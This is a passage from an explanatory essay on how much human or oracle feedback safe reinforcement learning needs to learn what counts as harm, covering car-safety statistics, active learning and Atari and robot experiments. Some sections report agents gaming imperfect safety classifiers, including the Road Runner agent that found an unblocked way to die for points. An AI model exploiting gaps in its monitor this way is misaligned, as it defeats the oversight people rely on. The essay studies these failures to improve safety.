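p(1 − m)D > (1 − p)fc.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and a fall does 1,000 times as much damage as a needless stop. A model that misses half of all harms and stops 5% of safe actions still prevents about ten times as much damage as it causes. It takes very little testing to establish that a model is at least this accurate. If it catches all the harms in five independent harmful cases, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 50%. If it raises no false alarms in 60 safe cases, we can be equally confident that its false alarm rate is below 5%.

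This comparison doesn't account for people becoming less careful because the model is there. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), notes that supervising a partly automated car is so monotonous that drivers lose focus, and that many drivers trust the system too much.

A model has to be considerably better before an agent can train against it. Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 routes, 100 of which cross a hazard, and the model detects 99 of those. If crossing a hazard is always quicker, an agent trained to take the quickest route that the model labels safe will take the one hazardous route it missed. The trained policy then does harm on every run, even though the model misses only 1% of hazardous routes. Bennett and colleagues point out that the usual theory assumes cases come from a fixed distribution, while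 reinforcement learning needs a harm model that stays accurate in the states that many different policies visit.

The developer has to sample the newly trained policy's actions and have the oracle label them, because an old test set can't show how often this policy acts harmfully. If the oracle finds no harm in 3,000 actions, each from a separate run, the policy's rate of harmful actions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the oracle finds harm, the developer can add the new labels to the training data, but the retrained policy then needs a new test.

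The strictest standard applies when the model replaces the person who would have made the judgement. It has to perform as well as that person on the same cases, and keep doing so as the cases change. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social media company Pinterest has applied a version of this standard. Each day Pinterest uses a language model that can also read images to label a sample of posts, then uses the labels to estimate what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. Before launch, the model has to reach a minimum quality on a set of posts labeled by experts. After launch, people check a random sample of its daily labels, and the team retests it on updated sets of expert-labeled posts in case the content, the policy or the model has changed.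 The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its labels cost about 95% less.

Pinterest's task is forgiving, because the company wants a total and can tolerate errors on single posts. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for removing the effect of known error rates. If the model catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable posts,

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

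With r = 90%, f = 1% and a measured share of 1.9%, the true share is about 1.0%. This estimate is right even though about half of the flagged posts are harmless. A safety layer can't make this correction, because knowing its miss rate doesn't undo the harm when it fails to stop a robot from falling down the stairs.

### How far a car has to drive

Replacing a human driver is the hardest test of this kind, because people are good at avoiding fatal crashes. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers. In 2013, those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All figures below are for 95% confidence.

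| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

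The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

The larger tests would also involve many deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. In the 11-billion-mile test, cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove their cars safe by test driving before release and need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

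Waymo has since driven much of this distance in commercial service. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, still with only about three crashes involving serious injury or worse, 95% fewer than the human benchmark. The 95% upper bound on its rate of such crashes is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence on serious crashes. It took far fewer miles than the billions in the table because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and a 95% reduction is much easier to detect than a 20% one.

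Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This method gets around the rarity of fatal crashes, but its results depend on how accurate the reconstructions are.

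An independent check by IIHS of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers don't, so the researchers first had to decide which crashes to count. They judged only 22% of 736 public-road crashes involving automated cars from several companies serious enough for a person to have called the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company disclosed its driverless mileage.

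Waymo's record also differs from a test of a finished model because the software kept changing. Most of Waymo's results pool every software and hardware version since the service began, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. These pooled results are good evidence about the fleet as a whole but weaker evidence about the latest release, which Waymo approves through a separate process before it carries passengers.

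## How many labels can be saved by choosing which cases to ask about?

Random labeling wastes many of the oracle's answers. If the owner has said that rolling forward is safe half a metre from the stairs, the robot learns nothing new from another "safe" at two metres. In active learning, the learner uses the oracle's earlier answers to choose which of many unlabeled cases to ask about next.

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) begins with a rule like the one for the stairs, a single threshold on a line. With randomly chosen cases, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, or about 1,000 when ε = 0.001. An active learner can instead record 1,000 distances without labels and sort them. The harmful distances all come before the safe ones, so the learner only has to find where the label changes. It asks about the middle distance,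 and the answer shows which half contains the change. Each further question halves the remaining possibilities, so ten questions are enough. To reach that error rate with 95% confidence, random labeling needs about 3,700 labels and this binary search needs 12.

The robot still has to observe all those distances, so the search saves labels but not interactions. One wrong answer also sends the search into the wrong half for good. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, there is a 65% chance of at least one mistake in ten answers. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) gives a method that is less sensitive to wrong answers and works even if no candidate rule is exactly right. Its bound on the number of labels is never worse than the usual bound for random labeling, and for some problems it is exponentially better.

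### Asking only where the candidates disagree

Most rules about harm depend on more than one quantity, so the search can't run along a single line. The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, extends the idea to any set of candidate rules. It keeps a version space, the set of candidates that fit every label so far. The region of disagreement is the set of cases that at least two of these candidates classify differently. CAL requests labels only for cases in this region. If the correct rule is among the candidates, any classification they all agree on must be right, so the other cases don't need labels.

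How many labels this saves depends on how fast the region shrinks. Suppose every remaining candidate misjudges at most a share r of cases. They may all misjudge different cases, so the region of disagreement can be much larger than r. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how much larger:

θ = the largest value, over all r, of P(region of disagreement among candidates within r of the true rule) / r.

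In the stairs example, a candidate within r of the true rule puts the edge of the danger zone slightly too near or too far. Together, these candidates disagree on a fraction 2r of cases, so θ = 2.

When θ is small, the learner needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. To halve its error from r to r/2, it only needs labels for cases inside a region of size θr, where an error rate of 1/(2θ) is enough. By the formula for random labels, this takes a number of labels proportional to θd, where d is the VC dimension, regardless of r. Reaching an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) halvings, or ten for ε = 0.001, so the total number of labels grows as θ × d × log(1/ε), leaving out smaller factors.

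### SABRE

An agent must also move around to find cases to ask about, and moving may be dangerous. The experiment by Bennett and colleagues described earlier used their algorithm SABRE (SAfe Binary-feedback REinforcement learning), which works as follows.

1. Keep every candidate safety rule that fits the labels so far.
2. Permit only the policies that all of these rules classify as safe, plus the one policy known to be safe from the start.
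3. Set the task aside and reward the agent for reaching states where the rules disagree about some action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a permitted policy that does this well.
4. Run that policy for a batch of episodes and record the states.
5. Between episodes, ask the oracle about every disputed action in those states. Repeat from step 3 several times, then return to step 1 and enlarge the set of permitted policies.

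After H enlargements, where H is the number of steps in an episode, the agent trains on the real reward using only permitted policies.

The vacuum cleaner can therefore stop at the top of the stairs and later ask whether rolling forward would have been safe, instead of trying it. Once the owner has settled which moves are safe in the hall, the robot can use them to reach the landing, where it meets new disputed moves. Each enlargement extends its knowledge by about one step of the episode, so H enlargements are enough.

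Bennett and colleagues reject a simpler agent that pursues its task and asks whenever it comes across a disputed action, because nothing ensures that the disputes get resolved. A robot that has found a high-reward route around the living room may hardly ever visit the hall, so disputes about actions there could remain unresolved.

Besides a correct candidate and a known safe policy, the analysis assumes that the ordinary algorithm can nearly maximise any reward while using only permitted policies. It also assumes that a limited number of policies, d_Π, can between them cover the states that any safe policy visits, and that the disagreement coefficient is at most d_θ under every safe policy. If A is the number of actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy earns within ε of the best safe policy's reward. Up to constants and smaller factors, this takes

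episodes: H⁴ × d_Π × d_θ² × d × log(1/δ) / ε, plus H × d_Π × n

labels: A × H² × d_Π × d_θ² × d × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ),

where n is the number of episodes the ordinary algorithm needs to solve one exploration problem to an accuracy of about ε/H². Here ε is lost reward and not the error of a harm model. Safety itself has no ε or δ, because if the correct rule is among the candidates, the agent never takes an unsafe action.

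Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the episode bound by at least 10 but the label bound by only about 1.5. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the episode bound by at least 16 and the label bound by 4.

The episode bound can be far worse than H⁴/ε, depending on the ordinary algorithm. For a problem with S states, one standard choice gives H⁸ × S⁴ × A / ε², before the factors for the safety rule. The experiment had 5 steps, 21 hidden states and 4 actions. With those values, the formula gives about 300 billion divided by ε², but the experiment took only 7,000 episodes. The bound is useful for seeing how the number of episodes grows, but not for predicting how many a problem will take.

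In the experiment, the agent could learn the safety rule quickly on a low-reward path or slowly on a high-reward one. SABRE took the low-reward path first and earned negative rewards for much of training, but ended close to the best possible return. It labeled 0.2% of state-action pairs, which is between 70 and 280 labels, depending on whether the count includes actions the agent could have taken but didn't.

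This small number is more informative than the clean safety record in all five replications, which the assumptions guaranteed. But the environment suited an algorithm that learns about safety before reward. The candidates were linear rules over features given to the agent, so a linear program could check whether they disagreed about an action. No exact check for a large neural network takes similarly little computation. Practical methods more often ask about states unlike those the agent has seen, as Chirra and colleagues do with an evaluator and Plaut and colleagues do with a mentor.

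### Why numbers can save questions

SABRE needs many of its questions because its oracle answers only yes or no. Numeric answers can locate a danger even if the robot asks only about safe places. In the earlier example of the stairs, suppose the owner gives rolling forward a safety score of 6 at 80 centimetres and 4 at 60. If the score falls at a constant rate, the robot can work out that it reaches zero at 20 centimetres. If the owner had only said "safe" both times, the robot would have to move closer and ask again.

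This advantage depends on knowing the shape of the line. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained classifiers on 200 recordings of simulated robots, each labeled by whether the run had exceeded its cost limit. A policy trained on the runs the classifier selected stayed within the limit on 11 of 15 tasks. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with the runs' numeric costs brought no improvement. But these costs were totals for whole runs, so they didn't show where the danger was. A score for each action might have helped more.

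### When harm occupies a small, unknown region

Active learning helps least with the harm that is hardest to find. Suppose a corridor is divided into 1,000 sections, and a cable may cross one of them, covering 0.1% of the corridor's length. A "safe" answer about one section rules out only that section, so the robot can't halve the remaining possibilities with each question. If there is a cable, the robot needs about 500 questions on average to find it, whatever order it asks in. Dasgupta proves more generally that some rules take a number of labels proportional to 1/ε to learn, however the learner chooses its questions and however much unlabeled data it has.

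The number of labels needed depends heavily on the size of the hazard. If a rug that the robot must avoid covers 5% of the corridor, it takes about 20 random questions to find the rug and two binary searches of about ten questions each to locate its edges. For a hazard that covers a share w of cases, the total is roughly 1/w + 2 log₂(1/ε) questions.

The disagreement coefficient shows the same problem. If there is no cable, each rule that places one somewhere in the corridor is wrong on only 0.1% of cases, but together these rules disagree about the whole corridor. The coefficient is therefore 1,000, and SABRE's bounds contain its square. SABRE would still be safe, because the robot would avoid every section where the rules disagree, but the robot would clean very little.

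Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, object that such lower bounds include the labels needed to prove that a rule is good. A learner can find a good rule with few labels. In the corridor, it could guess "no cable" before asking anything, and if there is no cable, it is already right. If there is one, random questions will find it after about 1/w labels, and w doesn't depend on ε. As ε shrinks, only the logarithmic part of the label count grows.

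As calculated in the previous section, holding the miss rate to 1% when one case in a thousand is harmful requires ε = 0.00001. In a corridor with one cable, random labeling would need several hundred thousand labels to reach that ε, whereas an active learner with a million recorded positions would need about 1,000 questions to find the cable and 40 more to locate both edges.

But safety depends as much on proving the rule correct as on finding it. After 200 "safe" answers about 200 different sections, a robot that guesses "no cable" may well be right, but if there is a cable, there is still an 80% chance that the robot hasn't asked about the section containing it.

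A person who knows where the cable is can end the search at once. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) lets the learner ask the person for a case that all of its remaining candidates get wrong. The paper compares this to building a hate speech filter by searching the web for examples instead of reading random text. In the corridor, one example of harm reduces the disagreement coefficient from about 1/ε to at most 4, and the number of labels from 1/ε to log(1/ε). With k separate hazards, the learner needs about k + log₂(1/ε) such searches. So an owner who points out each cable may save the robot most of its questions. But the guarantee assumes that the person always finds a mistake if one exists, so it doesn't cover an owner who has forgotten the cable behind the sofa.

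Unlabeled data can sometimes save labels too. Dasgupta gives an example in which a rare kind of case divides the candidates evenly and makes binary search possible again. If such cases are a share τ of the data, the learner has to look through about 1/τ unlabeled cases to find one. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) compares, for linear rules, a learner that picks from observed cases with one that can invent cases to ask about. If the observed cases spread out in all directions and don't pile up on any possible boundary, picking from them takes almost as few labels as inventing them. But with three or more inputs, no fixed number of unlabeled cases is enough for every such distribution. For any number, some distribution still requires about 1/ε labels. A robot has to visit a state to record it, so saving labels this way may require extra, possibly risky,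 interactions.

### Searching within a run

The structure of a task can also make binary search possible again. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) study harms from which an agent can't recover on its own, such as a robot arm knocking an object off a table. Every state after the fall is irreversible, so a run splits into reversible states followed by irreversible ones, like the sorted distances. The person labels the middle state, then repeats this in the half where the change must lie, so a run of 500 steps takes about nine labels instead of 500.

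In a simulated maze with trenches, the method labeled all 200,000 states using about 3,260 answers, while two earlier methods used 200,000 answers. For a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, it used about 8,700 answers, compared with 3 million for an earlier method. The agent also learned to predict when it was stuck and call for help, so nobody had to watch it. It asked for about 80 resets on one manipulation task and 124 on another, roughly one every 25,000 steps.

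These savings are only in human effort, because the agent still has to knock the object off the table before anyone can label the run. In the maze, the agent learned faster when it kept moving at random after it predicted it was stuck, because this gave it more examples of trenches. The method also requires that the harm be permanent. If the vacuum cleaner scuffs a wall and drives on, a label of "fine" at the end of the run doesn't show that it did no harm earlier.

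### Choosing what kind of question to ask

An agent can choose the form of a question as well as its subject. The method in Anand and Saisubramanian's *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) groups similar states and samples more from the groups where recent feedback most contradicted its harm model. It then picks a format, such as asking the person to approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a safe one. The choice is based on how useful each format has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for formats the method has rarely tried.

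Across four simulated tasks, the method caused about as much harm as the best alternative way of choosing questions, or less. Corrections worked with few queries but needed constant supervision, while simple approval needed more queries. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in a task with breakable vases. No people took part, and the simulated feedback was always immediate and accurate. The harm was also simple. In the navigation task, it depended on only three possible combinations of ground surface and puddles.

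An algorithm can request demonstrations that reveal danger without anyone entering it. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, assume that a demonstrator takes an efficient path around an obstacle the robot can't identify. Where the path bends tightly around something, it must be touching the obstacle's boundary. Their algorithm estimates the boundary, finds where the estimate is least certain, and requests a demonstration whose start and goal should make the path pass close to that spot. In simulations and on a real robot arm, this located the obstacles more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. The method relies on the demonstrator being efficient, since a cautious person who keeps well away from the obstacle would make it look larger than it is.

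Some uncertainty isn't worth resolving. SABRE seeks out disputes anywhere a safe policy can go, including states that the best policy would never visit. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study which recorded steps to label with rewards. They prove that the loss from missing labels depends on the uncertainty in states that the optimal policy visits. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so their algorithm requests labels for uncertain states from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable. With few labels, it came close to the performance of full labeling. The labels were for reward, not harm, but a similar rule might reduce the number of questions SABRE asks, provided that the agent stays away from anything left unresolved.

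### Why testing still needs random labels

The labels that an active learner collects can't also serve as its test set. It picks cases that are hard for its current candidates, so its error rate on them is a poor estimate of its error rate in use, and the rule of three doesn't apply. A developer who trains a model with 40 well-chosen labels may still need 3,000 random ones to show that the model's error rate is below 0.1%.

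Haroon and Fleming use the two kinds of label in separate steps. They first train a model on comparisons between short clips, where each label shows only which clip is safer, and use it to rank recorded runs. They then draw 200 runs at random, ask whether each exceeded its cost limit, and use the answers to decide where to cut off the ranking. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe. If no cutoff passes the test, it certifies no selection.

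It issued certificates on only 4 of the 15 tasks. Policies trained on the selected runs stayed within the cost limit on 12 tasks, including 8 without a certificate. The certificate covers only the training data, not the policy's behaviour.

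## How much feedback have reinforcement learning experiments needed?

The label counts derived so far assume that the cases come from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, the cases come from an agent that changes as it learns, so theory gives only a rough idea of how much feedback a harm model needs. Experiments give a better idea, though most have used simulated oracles.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

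In an early experiment with real people, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A researcher watched the agent play at reduced speed for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

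Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it still died 100 times per million frames with oversight, down from 5,000 without it.

An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had failed. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of Level 1 instead of moving on to the harder Level 2. The classifier blocked the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The classifier didn't classify this as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

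The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, which added about 7% to the human time. After they retrained the classifier, average deaths fell by 95%, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

The classifier also had to stay on permanently. Saunders and colleagues trained other agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Even an agent that had mastered Pong under the classifier's protection kept attempting a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. They attribute the continued attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites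 what a network learned about a danger it hasn't encountered for a while.

### The price of a harmful example

To see a given number of attempted catastrophes, a person has to watch everything the agent does in between. Saunders and colleagues therefore write the human time C as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs as examples.

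In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation (t), saw one harmful example per 166 observations (ρ) and needed 120 harmful examples (N). The person therefore watched about 20,000 observations, which took 4.4 hours. N was small because the forbidden zone is a simple concept, and ρ was small because an untrained agent makes mistakes often, which gave the person a harmful example about every two minutes.

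After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, perhaps one already trained on a similar game, each harmful example would have taken 22 hours of watching. Collecting 120 examples to teach a classifier where the bottom of the screen is would have taken about 110 days without a break. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum human time per observation at 0.1 seconds, and even at that speed, collecting the examples would have taken two weeks.

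As an agent gets safer, collecting each labelled example of attempted harm takes more hours of labour. Halving the rate of attempted harm doubles the time needed to collect the same number of examples. Liu and Feng described the same problem for driving data.

While a person blocks every catastrophe, a reckless agent wastes time but does no damage, so the best time to collect labels is when the agent is still incompetent. Saunders and colleagues even suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training. The person's mistakes then matter more, because there are more attempts to catch. If the person overlooks one attempt in 100, then 120 attempts lead to about one real catastrophe and 1,200 lead to about twelve.

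The examples also need variety. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a few blocked shots at the left barrier, it learned that it would not be penalized if it stayed to the left of that barrier, and for many episodes it never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

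This trick requires knowing where the danger is and being able to put the agent there. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an algorithm of the time might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

### Looking ahead with a learned simulator

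The Atari scheme is also limited to catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent, such as the paddle entering the forbidden zone. If a heavy vehicle is already sliding towards a wall, blocking its next action would not prevent the crash.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a learned model of how its environment behaves. Before each action, the agent uses the model to simulate the next several steps of its current policy. A group of classifiers trained on blocking decisions estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each simulated step. If the highest probability is above a threshold, a planner replaces the action with one that leads away from the danger. The agent also gets a bonus for exploring situations its model predicts poorly, but this shrinks near places the classifiers rate as dangerous.

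Xu and colleagues report that their method caused fewer catastrophes and learned faster than the earlier scheme on simulated control tasks. They gave both methods the same classifiers and planner, which makes the comparison fairer. But their method also differs in its penalties and exploration bonus, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

A learned simulator also lets people judge harm that hasn't happened. In ReQueST, people explore an environment safely, a model learns to simulate it from their recordings, and people then give feedback on simulated runs. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applies this method to a task in which an agent collects objects in a 3D world. The method needed 160 person-hours of exploration and 10 person-hours of feedback. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than with a standard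 algorithm. Apart from mistakes by the people exploring, there were close to none.

That total of 170 hours is nearly 40 times what Saunders and colleagues spent on each Atari game, although the task was harder. Judging harm took only 6% of the 170 hours. Most of the time went into showing the model what its environment looks like, so an estimate based on labels alone would leave out most of the human effort.

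More recently, researchers have tried to reduce the need for people to watch the agent. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to interrupt the first, what correction to make and when to hand back control, with a person as a backstop. This requires less human attention, but the second agent can also be wrong, and the person has to notice when it is.

### Finding the step to blame

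People can also judge runs after they finish, which removes the need to react in time but doesn't prevent harm during those runs. The main technical problem is working out which steps made a run unsafe.

Chirra and colleagues' algorithm, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), learns which steps are safe from labels on whole segments. It gives every step its segment's label, as in the earlier example of the landing, which causes some false alarms near real hazards. An alternative is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these to get the probability that the whole segment is safe, but over long segments the product becomes so small that training is unstable. If each of 500 steps has an estimated 99% chance of being safe, the product is only 0.7%, and at 90% per step it is about 10⁻²³.

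To save labels, RLSF shows the oracle only novel runs, which it finds as follows.

1. Draw a fixed number of random planes through the space of states.
2. For each state, record which side of each plane it is on. States with the same record count as the same state.
3. Ask about a run if it contains at least a set number of states that haven't appeared in the labeled data.

The agent does many new things early in training and fewer later, so the questions taper off without a schedule. In one comparison, RLSF used feedback on an average of 1,950 runs and did better than methods that chose 2,000 runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. The number of questions depends partly on how finely the designer divides the states. One task used 11 planes to divide them, which gives at most 2,048 groups to ask about.

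Across 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, the oracle judged between about 650 and 7,900 runs. On seven of the tasks, it gave one label to a whole run of 500 or 1,000 steps. On the other four tasks and in the driving scenarios, it had to label every step. Those four tasks contained small obstacles that the agent touched only briefly, so it was hard to tell from a longer segment's label which steps were unsafe. In the driving scenarios, the untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment contained a violation, and a classifier can't learn anything if every label is "unsafe".

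Labeling individual steps takes a person a long time. On the task with the most queries, 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps come to 7.9 million labels. At the 0.8 seconds per observation that Pong required, a person would need 73 days of nonstop work. Even to mark only the bad moments, a person would still have to skim the recordings. Chirra and colleagues didn't need a person because they used a script that read the true cost, but they list the expense of such labels as a limitation.

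On the seven tasks that allowed no violations, the final policies committed violations in up to 1.9% of steps. The worst case was a robot circling inside boundaries, which made about ten unsafe steps in every 500. The best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost made two. The four obstacle tasks allowed some cost, and RLSF stayed within the limit on three and slightly exceeded it on the fourth.

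The same labels can also help train more than one agent. Chirra and colleagues took the harm model they learned with a simple robot and used it, without new labels, to train a more complicated robot with different movements. On both tasks, the second robot had fewer violations than one trained on the true cost function, though it earned less reward. Labeling data for a harm model is easier to justify if a developer can use the model to train many agents.

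### When the limit is also unknown

RLSF requires a known limit on acceptable cost. In TraCeS, a method by Low and colleagues, the oracle's only feedback is whether a run has been acceptable so far, and the agent is given neither a definition of harm nor a limit on it.

TraCeS estimates a factor between 0 and 1 for each step. Multiplying the factors up to a given step gives the probability that the run is still acceptable. If this probability drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at some step, that step's factor is 0.5, which marks it as a major contributor to the violation. A harmless step has a factor near 1, even if it comes after a violation. Each factor also depends on the earlier steps, so a swerve that is acceptable the first time can be a violation the tenth time.

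TraCeS turns each factor into a cost by taking its negative logarithm, so a factor of 0.5 becomes a cost of 0.69 and a factor of 1 becomes a cost of 0. The costs add up along a run, so an ordinary CMDP algorithm can use them. The designer sets the cost limit by choosing how often runs must be acceptable. For 90%, the limit is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Using logarithms and capping the cost of any single step also avoids the collapsing product that RLSF was designed to get around.

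Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. With about 2,600 to 8,800 labeled runs per task, the average cost of the final policies was below 25 on all 12. It stayed below 25 with only 1,000 labeled runs, although reward fell by a quarter on one walking task. These averages are over eight repetitions whose costs varied widely (in one case, the mean was 22 and the standard deviation was 18), so some individual policies probably exceeded the limit.

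TraCeS selects runs for feedback where its cost estimate is least certain, but selecting them this way helped less than one might expect. When Low and colleagues picked the 1,000 runs at random, the average cost was still within the limit on 10 of the 12 tasks.

The run counts understate the feedback in two ways. On most tasks, the oracle labeled each run every 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps came with 50 labels. A person could supply all 50 by noting when the run first became unacceptable, but that still gives much more information than a single label at the end. With 5,000 end-of-run labels instead, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, and on one it was 51. The counts also leave out the labeled recordings on which the model trained beforehand. These recordings helped, but the policies also met the limit on four tasks without them.

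Wrong labels did more damage on some tasks than others. With 5% of labels wrong, the average cost for a hopping robot rose from 18 to 34, while the other three tasks stayed within the limit. With 20% wrong, three of the four exceeded it. Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which seems overstated given the hopping robot's result.

In a small additional test, a person labeled 100 runs per repetition according to whether a simulated cheetah fell over within 150 steps. After training, the cheetah stayed up in 20 of 30 runs, compared with 15 for RLSF. Thirty runs are too few to show which method is better, but falling in a third of them is far from safe.

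### Filling in the numbers of a known rule

Prior knowledge can replace many labels. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) give their algorithm the form of the safety rule, so it has to learn only the numbers. For example, a circling robot must never go past a certain point on the left or right, and the algorithm has to learn where those two points are.

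The algorithm starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs. It finds the numbers that best separate the two groups, trains a policy under the resulting rule, and asks the oracle to label 50 runs of that policy. It then refits the numbers with the new labels and repeats until at least 90% of the new runs are safe, or 75% on the hardest task. On average this took 9 rounds for the two boundaries, 17 for the positions of eight hazards (16 numbers) and 6 for a single speed limit. Including the first 20 runs, the totals are 470, 870 and 320 labels.

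These numbers are small compared with those for RLSF, but large for such simple rules. In the idealised setting of the previous section, binary search would find two boundaries with about 20 well-chosen questions. Here the oracle judged whole runs, which didn't show where a violation happened, and the runs came from the latest policy rather than being chosen to locate the boundaries.

The table compares these experiments. Costs are averages per run, and "limit" is the cost the task allowed.

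| Source | Task | Feedback | Violations left | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Pong | About 20,000 observations | None | Human |
| Saunders and colleagues | Road Runner | About 20,000 frames, then 20 minutes of corrections | 1 death per 10,000 frames | Human |
| Chirra and colleagues | Swimming robot | 647 whole runs | 0.01% of steps (limit 0) | Simulated |
| Chirra and colleagues | Circling robot | 890 whole runs | 1.9% of steps (limit 0) | Simulated |
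| Chirra and colleagues | Reaching a goal past obstacles | 7,892 runs, every step labeled | Cost 35 (limit 40) | Simulated |
| Low and colleagues | Two-legged walker | 5,735 runs | Cost 24 (limit 25) | Simulated |
| Low and colleagues | Two-legged walker, small budget | 1,000 runs | Cost 23 (limit 25) | Simulated |
| Low and colleagues | Cheetah staying upright | 100 runs | Falls in 1 run in 3 | Human |
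| Yifru and Baheri | Circling robot | 470 runs | Cost 8.4 (limit 0) | Simulated |
| Yifru and Baheri | Reaching a goal past hazards | 870 runs | Cost 24 (limit 0) | Simulated |
| Yifru and Baheri | Running cheetah | 320 runs | Cost 0.6 (limit 0) | Simulated |

The counts vary a lot between papers, even for one algorithm. On the walker, RLSF used about 4,200 labeled runs in tests by Chirra and colleagues, but about 15,200 in tests by Low and colleagues, with a different cost limit and labels every 20 steps. I would trust these figures to within a factor of ten at best.

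Most of the oracles were also scripts that knew the true cost, so their feedback didn't include the mistakes people make when they get tired, change their minds or overlook a brief collision. The table also leaves out the harm done during training. A person tried to block that harm only in the Atari experiments.

### Results from 2026

Some recent experiments used far fewer labels. Haroon and Fleming trained their classifiers on only 200 labeled recordings, and they give two reasons why so few were enough. Each recording has about 1,000 steps, so labeling 200 whole runs gives rough labels to about 200,000 states. Safety in their benchmark tasks also depends on a few simple features of the state, which makes safe and unsafe states easy to separate. The low count is therefore due as much to the benchmarks as to the method. It is harder to tell from a car's state whether it is overtaking recklessly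 than how fast it is going.

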